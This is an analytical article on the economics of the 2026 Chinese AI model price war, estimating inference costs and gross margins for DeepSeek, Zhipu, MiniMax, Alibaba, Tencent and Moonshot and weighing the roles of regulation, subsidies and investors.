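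The 82.9% margin is an average, so V4-Flash could have made a loss while other models made up for it. But if DeepSeek had only broken even on V4-Flash and had a 90% margin on everything else, V4-Flash could have supplied at most 8% of API revenue. Even if the other models had cost nothing to run, the limit would be 17%. A share that small is possible because V4-Flash was so cheap, but it is unlikely because V4-Flash was one of the most used models on OpenRouter.

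The average also reflects the V4 models more than the seven-month period suggests, because much of the revenue must have come after V4's launch in April. DeepSeek's annualised revenue had reached $400 million to $500 million by mid-July, and one month at that rate brings in about half of what the company earned from January to July.

The gap between the two margins probably reflects the cost of the free chatbot. If nearly all the revenue came from the API, running the API cost about 81 million yuan, leaving another 182 million yuan of direct costs. DeepSeek had about 130 million monthly users in June, according to 张贝贝 (2026) in *DeepSeek冲刺IPO，Kimi们可能要重新定价了*, so those remaining costs come to 0.2 yuan, or about 3 cents, per user per month.

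The weakest point in these figures is how DeepSeek divides the cost of its machines. It spent 11 billion yuan on infrastructure in seven months but counted only about 260 million as the direct cost of its services. Much of the rest must have gone on research or on chips that will last for years. If DeepSeek had charged another 3.6% of its infrastructure spending to the API, the API's gross profit would have disappeared. Nobody outside the company can check the division yet. A prospectus would include audited accounts, but in late October DeepSeek was still preparing for a possible Shanghai listing early in 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

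If the leaked margin is roughly right, DeepSeek was not losing money on each request before it raised prices in August. That strengthens the case that a shortage of chips was the main reason for the increase. The increase still helped its finances. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* credits it with part of the rise in annualised revenue, which more than doubled within a few months.

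### An outside estimate of the cost

SemiAnalysis works out the cost from its own measurements of how fast each chip runs a model. For V4-Pro on Nvidia's B300, using the real coding sessions in AgentX, the calculation is:

71,955 tokens per second × 3,600 seconds = 259 million tokens per hour

$2.26 per hour / 259 million tokens = $0.0087 per million tokens

The $2.26 is the cost to a very large company that owns its chips. At the retail rental price of $4.25, the result is $0.016. Both results count cached input, which makes up nearly all the input in AgentX and takes very little computation.

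At V4-Flash's July prices and a cache hit rate of 96%, DeepSeek would have charged $0.0013, or $0.0091 per million tokens, for the median AgentX request, which has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. That would have covered the cost of running V4-Flash on a company-owned B300 even if the model had been as expensive to run as V4-Pro, which uses nearly four times as many parameters per token.

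V4-Flash's real cost must have been lower. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts the cost of V4-Flash's successor, V4.1-Flash, at $0.004 on the B300. V4.1-Flash reads text more efficiently, so V4-Flash's cost was probably between $0.004 and $0.009, which gives a gross margin of 4% to 56% for this kind of work.

That is well below the leaked 82.9%. One likely reason is that many API customers send more fresh input and ask for longer answers, and DeepSeek charges at least fifty times as much for those tokens as for cached ones. DeepSeek also runs its models on a larger scale than a test installation, with software written specially for them.

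Estimates for ordinary chat vary more. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* gives a cost of $0.30 per million tokens for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. V4-Flash earned about $0.16 per million on such requests in July. If its cost were lower than V4 Pro's in proportion to its active parameters, it would be about $0.08, half the price. Software improvements can also change costs quickly. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Says Blackwell Software Optimizations Cut DeepSeek V4 Token Costs* says Nvidia reported that the cost of running V4 on one of its newer systems fell from about $0.30 to $0.06 in roughly a month on the same hardware. Nvidia sells the chips, so it probably chose a favourable case.

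### The cost on older chips

American export rules keep the B300 out of China, so DeepSeek's costs may be different. Its own 2025 figures allow a rough check. Each H800 chip then processed about 9,200 input tokens or 1,850 output tokens per second. At those speeds, the standard agent session takes:

- 54 seconds of one chip's time for the 500,000 tokens of fresh input
- 54 seconds for the 100,000 tokens of output

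At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour, those 108 seconds cost 6 cents.

The 9.5 million cached tokens have to come from storage. At V4-Flash's 3,600 bytes per token, that is about 34 gigabytes, which takes 3.4 seconds over a connection of 10 gigabytes per second. Even if a whole eight-chip server stood idle during the transfer, the idle time would cost only 1.5 cents. DeepSeek charged 2.7 cents for the cached tokens in July, so its very low cache-hit price may well have covered its costs too.

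The total comes to 7.5 cents, compared with a price of 12.5 cents. If half the input that DeepSeek processed in 2025 came from the cache, its speed for fresh input was half as high, which raises the total to about 10.5 cents.

These speeds are for V3 and R1, which use nearly three times as many parameters per token as V4-Flash, so V4-Flash should be cheaper to run. But agents send much longer texts than most users did in 2025, and servers are never busy all the time. DeepSeek needed reasonably full servers to make a profit at the July price, and in August it had more requests than it could easily handle.

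### Involution and the law on selling below cost

The Chinese government has warned technology companies against involution, or self-defeating competition, which had already driven down the prices of solar panels and electric cars, Semafor reported. China's Price Law bans selling below cost only when the aim is to drive out competitors or monopolise a market. In July 2025, as part of its campaign against involution, the government published a draft revision of the law with clearer criteria for identifying such sales.

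The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since 15 October 2025, forbids online platforms from making their merchants sell below cost. Lawmakers wrote that rule with shopping and delivery platforms in mind, and it does not cover a company that sets the price of its own model, as DeepSeek does.

A case against V4-Flash under the Price Law would be difficult. A regulator would have to show that the price was below cost and that DeepSeek meant to eliminate competitors or take over the market. Whether the price was below cost would depend on which costs count. V4-Flash probably earned more than it cost to run, but not enough to pay for the research behind it. If research counted, almost every AI company would be selling below cost.

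Below-cost pricing would be easier to show for free models, since zero is below any measure of cost. Baidu gave away two light models in 2024, and Zhipu let developers use 44 trillion tokens of GLM-5.3-Flash for free in August 2026. But a short free trial is ordinary marketing and would not prove intent to eliminate competitors.

Semafor mentions warnings but no order or fine over the price of an AI model. DeepSeek attributed its August price increase to the need to allocate resources, not to pressure from a regulator.

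### Do subsidies keep the price war going?

The government also helps AI companies pay for computing and energy. Semafor cites experts who say this drives involution by keeping unprofitable companies solvent. A company that loses money on every sale would normally run out of cash eventually and have to close or raise its prices, but subsidies let it keep selling at a loss, and its competitors have to match its prices.

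V4-Flash's price does not seem to require subsidies, however. Umans ran it on chips that are unavailable in China and charged the same for input as DeepSeek had in July. SemiAnalysis's estimates also use ordinary market costs.

Cheap electricity can't explain much. Suppose a chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity then costs 12 cents an hour, or 6% of a $2 hourly rent for the chip, so even free electricity would make little difference to the price of a token. Subsidies for computing could matter far more, since one that paid half the rent would nearly halve the cost of running a model.

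The AI industry also differs from the solar industry, where Chinese factories could make far more panels than they could sell. DeepSeek had too few chips in the summer of 2026, and it raised its prices when demand grew. Excess capacity can't have caused a price war among companies that were turning customers away or slowing their service.

The experts' argument applies better to weaker companies. DeepSeek can earn money at a price that would ruin a competitor with a larger KV cache or less traffic. If subsidies keep such competitors in business, more companies offer discounts, even though subsidies did not set V4-Flash's price.

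Private investors can have the same effect, and in DeepSeek's case they provided far more money. DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in its first funding round in June, including 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. TechNode reported that by October it had completed a second round of $15 billion, nearly double its original target. DeepSeek could easily have afforded to sell V4-Flash at a loss. Developers were spending about $320,000 a week on the model on OpenRouter in early July. At that rate, losing a dollar for every dollar of those sales would have cost about $17 million a year.

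### State money in DeepSeek

The Chinese state supplied a small part of the money in DeepSeek's first funding round, though Semafor calls it a significant investor. The national fund for the AI industry invested about 980 million yuan, less than 2% of the total, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026). Tencent invested ten times as much, and the battery maker CATL and a related fund five times as much.

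The state fund does have a privileged position. It was the only outside investor to buy shares in DeepSeek directly, while the others had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, which gives them financial information but no votes. According to 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构*, the fund also planned to invest again in the second round, and an investment company owned by the city of Hefei was joining that round as a new investor.

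The state may have helped more by changing the listing rules. On 17 June 2026 the Shanghai stock exchange opened its technology board, the STAR Market, to AI model companies that do not yet make steady profits. Until then, this listing route had mainly served developers of new drugs. 张贝贝 thinks the timing suited DeepSeek very well. The change also lets other loss-making AI companies raise money from the public, so they can keep their prices low for longer without a subsidy.

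## What the price war did to Chinese AI firms' margins

A price cut lowers a company's gross margin unless the cost of each token falls at least as fast:

new margin = 1 − (1 − old margin) × (1 − cost cut) / (1 − price cut)

Here *1 − old margin* is what the company spends to earn one yuan. Zhipu's API business had a gross margin of 24.6% in the first half of 2026, so each yuan of revenue cost it about 0.75 yuan. If Zhipu had halved its prices without lowering its costs, it would have spent about 0.75 yuan to earn 0.50 yuan. The table applies the formula to price cuts of different sizes.

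| Price cut | Margin if costs stay the same | Cost cut needed to break even | Cost cut needed to keep 24.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | none | 10% |
| 24.6% | 0% | none | 24.6% |
| 50% | −51% | 34% | 50% |
| 80% | −277% | 73% | 80% |

OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July, and DeepSeek cut V4-Pro's by 75% in April. DeepSeek had far more room to cut prices than Zhipu. At DeepSeek's leaked API margin of 82.9%, an 80% price cut would still have left a margin of 14.5%.

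Selling more tokens makes up for a lower price only if each token still earns a gross profit. If its cost per token had stayed the same, Zhipu would have had to sell 68% more tokens after a 10% price cut to earn the same gross profit, and more than five times as many after a 20% cut. Higher sales also lower the cost of each token, because the machines are used more fully.

### Zhipu: higher prices, lower total margin

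Zhipu's revenue rose by 400% to 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026, but its gross margin fell from 50.0% to 26.4%, according to Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The margin on its API business rose over the same period. The overall margin fell because Zhipu's sales shifted from a high-margin business to a lower-margin one.

| | Share of revenue, first half of 2025 | Gross margin | Share of revenue, first half of 2026 | Gross margin |
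|---|---|---|---|---|
| API and other cloud services | 15.2% | −0.4% | 86.5% | 24.6% |
| Models installed on customers' own servers | 84.8% | 59.1% | 13.5% | 37.9% |
| Whole company | 100% | 50.0% | 100% | 26.4% |

The company's margin is the average of its two businesses' margins, weighted by revenue. If both had kept their 2025 margins, the change in their shares of revenue alone would have reduced the company's margin from 50.0% to 7.6%. The rise in the API margin added back almost 22 percentage points, and the fall in the margin on installed models took away about three.

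That last fall had little to do with token prices. Zhipu's revenue from general-purpose models for companies fell by 55%, but the direct cost of supplying them fell by only about 37%, partly because delivery and maintenance costs are hard to reduce. The company also spent heavily on customizing agents for individual customers.

CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reported that Zhipu's total margin had already fallen from 56.3% in 2024 to 41.0% in 2025. The two figures for 2025 imply a margin of about 38% in the second half of that year.

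Price cuts cannot explain the fall in 2026, because Zhipu was raising its prices. 钛媒体's *智谱和MiniMax，进入“低价增长”时代* (2026) reports that the company charged 83% more for its API in the first quarter and use still grew by 400%. By the end of August, the average API price was about 101% higher than at the start of the year.

### Doubled prices and a modest margin

Zhipu also reported that its cost per token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year. If the price doubles and the cost falls by four-fifths, the margin should be enormous. Zhipu's API margin for 2025 was 18.9%, so the formula, with the price increase entered as a negative cut, gives:

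1 − 0.811 × 0.20 / 2.01 = 92%

The reported margin was 24.6%. Part of the gap arises because the margin is an average for January to June, while the price figure runs to 31 August. But most of the price increase came in the first quarter, so the difference in dates matters more for the costs. Zhipu links the savings to a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips, and it first served very heavy traffic entirely from such chips in August. Much of the saving may therefore have come too late to show up in these accounts.

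The average price probably also excludes many tokens. Zhipu's management put its August ARR at $1.6 billion (10.8 billion yuan), according to 财新's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). That is about 900 million yuan a month, roughly 33 times the average monthly API revenue of about 27 million yuan in the second half of 2025. Token volume grew more than 40-fold over roughly the same period.

Revenue per token therefore seems to have fallen a little instead of doubling. Management also gave a higher figure of over $2 billion, based on a single week's revenue, but even on that figure revenue per token was about the same as before. The most likely explanation is that the 101% applies to tokens billed at API rates, while many other tokens came from fixed-fee coding subscriptions.

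Cached input has a similar effect, because it counts fully towards token use but earns far less than fresh input. As agents do more of the work, a company can report very rapid growth in token use but much slower growth in revenue.

### MiniMax: more than twice the revenue, little more profit

MiniMax's gross margin rose from 12.1% in the first half of 2025 to 17.9% in the first half of 2026. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) credits the increase mainly to more efficient infrastructure. However, the margin had nearly halved from 33.7% in the second half of 2025, according to Huxiu's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026).

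| | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $48.6 million | $116.6 million | +140% |
| Cost of sales | $32.2 million | $95.8 million | +197% |
| Gross profit | $16.4 million | $20.8 million | +27% |
| Gross margin | 33.7% | 17.9% | −15.8 points |

The figures for late 2025 come from subtracting first-half revenue from annual revenue and applying Huxiu's margin. MiniMax's revenue rose $68 million from the previous six months, but its gross profit rose only about $4.4 million, or 6.5 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

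A shift in MiniMax's mix of businesses, like Zhipu's, is a plausible cause, but MiniMax does not publish separate margins for each business. Its API platform and other services for companies brought in 63.4% of revenue, up from 30.3% a year earlier. The rest came from its own products, such as the video generator Hailuo AI.

Price competition may have contributed too. DeepSeek and Xiaomi made large cuts in April and May, and MiniMax sold to the same price-conscious developers. But MiniMax also charged much more for its new model in June, according to a headline in 财新's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). The company's results do not show the size of each effect separately.

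A low gross margin is a bigger problem for these companies than for most software firms, which can serve another customer at almost no cost. In 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026), the entrepreneur Li Di compares selling tokens to renting out cloud computers, because every token uses computing and electricity. He sees the move to API sales as a return to a familiar business, with the advantage of avoiding the slow, expensive work of installing models for individual customers.

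### What August's revenue adds

Both sets of accounts end on 30 June, a month before DeepSeek released the official V4-Flash, so they don't show the effects of that model, DeepSeek's price rise of 17 August or the discounts that followed. If the ARR figure is right, Zhipu's revenue in August alone was nearly as much as in the whole first half.

Zhipu's ARR rose from $1 billion in early July to $1.6 billion in August, so V4-Flash did not stop its growth. MiniMax reported an ARR of over $800 million for August. Huxiu warns that the two figures are not comparable, because Zhipu multiplied the month's revenue by 12 and MiniMax multiplied a week's by 52. Using a recent week gives a higher figure when a company is growing quickly, and would have raised Zhipu's by at least 25%.

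Comparing ARR with the costs in the first-half accounts gives a rough estimate of the gross margin each company needs to cover its research, sales and administration.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue implied by August's ARR | 900 million yuan | $67 million |
| Monthly spending on research, sales and administration, first half of 2026 | 402 million yuan | $59 million |
| Gross margin needed to cover that spending | 45% | 89% |
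| Actual gross margin, first half of 2026 | 26.4% | 17.9% |

In the first half, Zhipu could not have covered this spending even with a gross margin of 100%. At its August revenue, it could cover the spending with a lower gross margin than DeepSeek's API already earned. MiniMax was much further from covering its spending. Both companies are likely to spend more as they train larger models, which would raise the margins they need.

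Zhipu and MiniMax have enough investor money to stay in a price war for years without breaking even. Zhipu raised about HK$31.4 billion from a share sale in July (李, 2026, *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*), enough to cover more than six years of losses at its first-half rate. MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, and 财新 reported that it raised another HK$16 billion in July.

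Investors relied on higher forecasts. Several banks had expected Zhipu's 2026 revenue to exceed 5 billion yuan, and Goldman Sachs had predicted 8.5 billion, according to 吕 (2026), in *智谱2026上半年超去年全年营收，不及市场预期凸显竞争压力*. If revenue stayed at August's level through December, the year's total would be about 6 billion, enough to meet the lower forecasts but well short of Goldman's.

### Alibaba's cloud became more profitable

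Alibaba and Tencent have published results for July to September, a period that includes the weeks of fiercest competition. Neither reports a margin for its AI models alone, so their results give only indirect evidence of how the price war affected those margins.

Alibaba's cloud and computing business had revenue of 61 billion yuan, up 53% from a year earlier, 凤凰网 reported. AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan of that. The business's adjusted EBITA (profit before interest, taxes and amortisation) rose 121% and was equal to 14.5% of revenue. These figures imply a margin of about 10% a year earlier.

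Unlike gross profit, EBITA also subtracts sales costs and other overheads, so an EBITA margin of 14.5% is a better result than a gross margin of 14.5%.

But the cloud business does not bear the full cost of Alibaba's models. Alibaba (2026) said in its June-quarter results that it had reorganised, putting the laboratories that develop its models and the Qwen consumer and office products into a separate division. The cloud business can therefore earn money on the computers that run Qwen while the cost of developing it falls in the other division. That division had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan in the September quarter, up 51%.

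The growth also used a lot of cash. Alibaba's free cash flow, the money left after investment, was −34.5 billion yuan for the quarter. 东方财富网's *阿里最新财报* (2026) reports that the company attributed the decline mainly to cloud infrastructure spending. Capital spending rose by 60%, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). Companies deduct the cost of servers from profits over several years, so most of this spending will reduce profits in later quarters. If chip rents fell in the meantime, the cloud margin could shrink again.

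### Tencent made less because of its new AI products

Tencent's total gross margin hardly changed, falling from 56.4% in the third quarter of 2025 to 55.9% a year later, according to figures in its results announcement (2026). But operating profit fell by 7% to 59.1 billion yuan. Tencent spent nearly 10 billion yuan more on administration and research, which do not count towards gross margin.

卫夕指北 (2026) reported in *小微日活3000万* that Tencent's new AI products lost 15.2 billion yuan in the quarter. That is more than seven times what Zhipu lost in six months. DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026) reported that without those products, Tencent's adjusted operating profit would have risen by 8% to 83.3 billion yuan. A comparison with the previous year's results suggests that the loss roughly tripled, from about 4.5 billion yuan.

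WorkBuddy, Tencent's agent for office work, shows how little revenue a token can bring in. Over seven days in November, its annualized revenue was more than $500 million and its users consumed over 100 trillion tokens a day, so Tencent received about 1.4 cents per million tokens. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices for V4.1-Flash, a million tokens in the standard agent session's mix cost 1.6 cents.

The comparison is unfair to Tencent, because WorkBuddy was free until 15 November and many of those tokens earned nothing. Tencent also runs some of the models on its own machines. But 卫夕指北 notes that the $500 million is gross revenue, from which Tencent has to pay the makers of any models it buys through an API. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that WorkBuddy had become the largest customer of almost every Chinese open-weights model. Cheap models from DeepSeek and Zhipu therefore reduce Tencent's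 costs but also compete with Tencent's own models.

Growth in Tencent's cloud business sped up from 21% to 35%, and its gross margin rose. In *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* (李, 2026), the company's founder, Ma Huateng, credits WorkBuddy and a decision to devote more of Tencent's computing capacity to renting out chips and selling access to models. But the advertising business's gross margin fell five percentage points to 52%, partly because of the cost of running AI.

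Tencent expects heavy spending on computing to continue until 2028, according to 财新's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). In the third quarter it spent 81.4 billion yuan on equipment and other long-term assets, more than six times as much as a year earlier. It also went from net cash of 58.2 billion yuan at the end of June to net debt of 13.7 billion yuan.

### Moonshot had more customers than it could serve

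Moonshot has not published comparable accounts, so the best evidence of its position is a Caixin report on 20 July that it had stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3. Because Moonshot was turning away customers at K3's high price, it was under little pressure to cut the price, and it had not done so by late October.

High prices do not guarantee a high margin, though. K3 needs many chips, and a shortage raises what Moonshot pays for them. Moonshot's margin could be well above Zhipu's or below it.

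### Who will keep the profits?

The investment bank Haitong International expected cheap models to move profits from model makers to the companies that provide the computing. A Sina report, *海通国际：AI模型价格战升级* (2026), summarises the bank's argument of 5 August. Once a model like V4-Flash can do most routine work, businesses switch models more readily and no single API is scarce. Lower prices also make people use far more tokens, and cloud companies earn money from that use whichever model is popular. Haitong therefore recommended caution about model makers and favoured clouds, chips, servers and data centres.

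The September quarter fits this prediction fairly well, since cloud margins rose at both Alibaba and Tencent. But a shortage of computing capacity would have raised them even without a price war. Haitong also based its note on V4-Flash's July price, which lasted only 12 more days. And Zhipu, the kind of company Haitong was wary of, increased its monthly revenue by 60% in less than two months.

Morgan Stanley took a more favourable view of model makers. According to 吕, the bank found that companies were starting to compete on ability instead of price. It pointed to more sensible pricing, stricter licences for open models and a jump in model size. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max fits all three trends, since it is fairly expensive, has limits on resale and is very large.

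吕's article appeared on 1 September. Nine days later, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash at a lower price and under a licence that let anyone resell it. Morgan Stanley's description still fits the most capable models, but price remained central for cheaper ones.

JPMorgan doubted that Zhipu could stay ahead of other Chinese developers, and a company that falls behind has little to justify a high price. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, JPMorgan cut the multiple it used to estimate Zhipu's long-term value from 30 to 20 and described Zhipu as one of several leading laboratories rather than the lasting leader. K3 cost far more than Zhipu's GLM-5.2, so the cut was not a response to a cheaper rival.

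Other analysts also became less willing to pay for growth, even when they expected more of it:

- Jefferies raised its revenue forecasts for 2026 to 2029 by 37% to 119%, but valued Zhipu's API business at 30 times its ARR instead of 50. As 钛媒体 calculates, ARR would have to be 67% higher to make up for the change.
- Huatai Securities raised its forecasts too and cut its multiple of 2029 sales from 27 to 20.
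- CMB International kept its recommendation to buy the shares, citing August's ARR and Zhipu's target of $2.4 billion by the end of the year.

Jefferies also estimated that two customers each supplied more than $250 million of Zhipu's ARR, and together at least 31% of the total. Customers of that size can demand discounts. They can also switch providers easily, because Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Alibaba all accept requests in OpenAI's format.

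Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, responded to such doubts by describing two price curves, 第一财经 reported. He said the price of any given level of ability will keep falling, but companies can still charge more for models that make new tasks possible or succeed much more often. In his view, customers pay for the finished task and care little about tokens.

Haitong made almost the same exception, expecting the best models to keep their premium in complex reasoning, reliable code and critical tasks. The disagreement is about how much work needs such a model and how long a company can stay ahead.

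Zhipu's record supports its chairman on the first point. Customers accepted an 83% price increase in early 2026 and used the models more, because the new ones could handle coding jobs that the old ones could not. But the record also suggests that a lead may not last long. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, and by late August it was selling GLM-5.3-Flash, which it describes as better, for a tenth of the price.

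If a customer switches to that model and uses the same number of tokens, Zhipu's revenue from that customer falls by 90%. Starting from its first-half API margin, Zhipu would have to cut its cost per token by 87% to break even on that customer, and by 90% to keep that margin. Its reported saving of 80% would not be enough on its own, although the new model uses fewer than half as many parameters per token as GLM-5.2. If Zhipu keeps to last year's timetable, it will publish its margin for the second half of 2026 at the end of March 2027.
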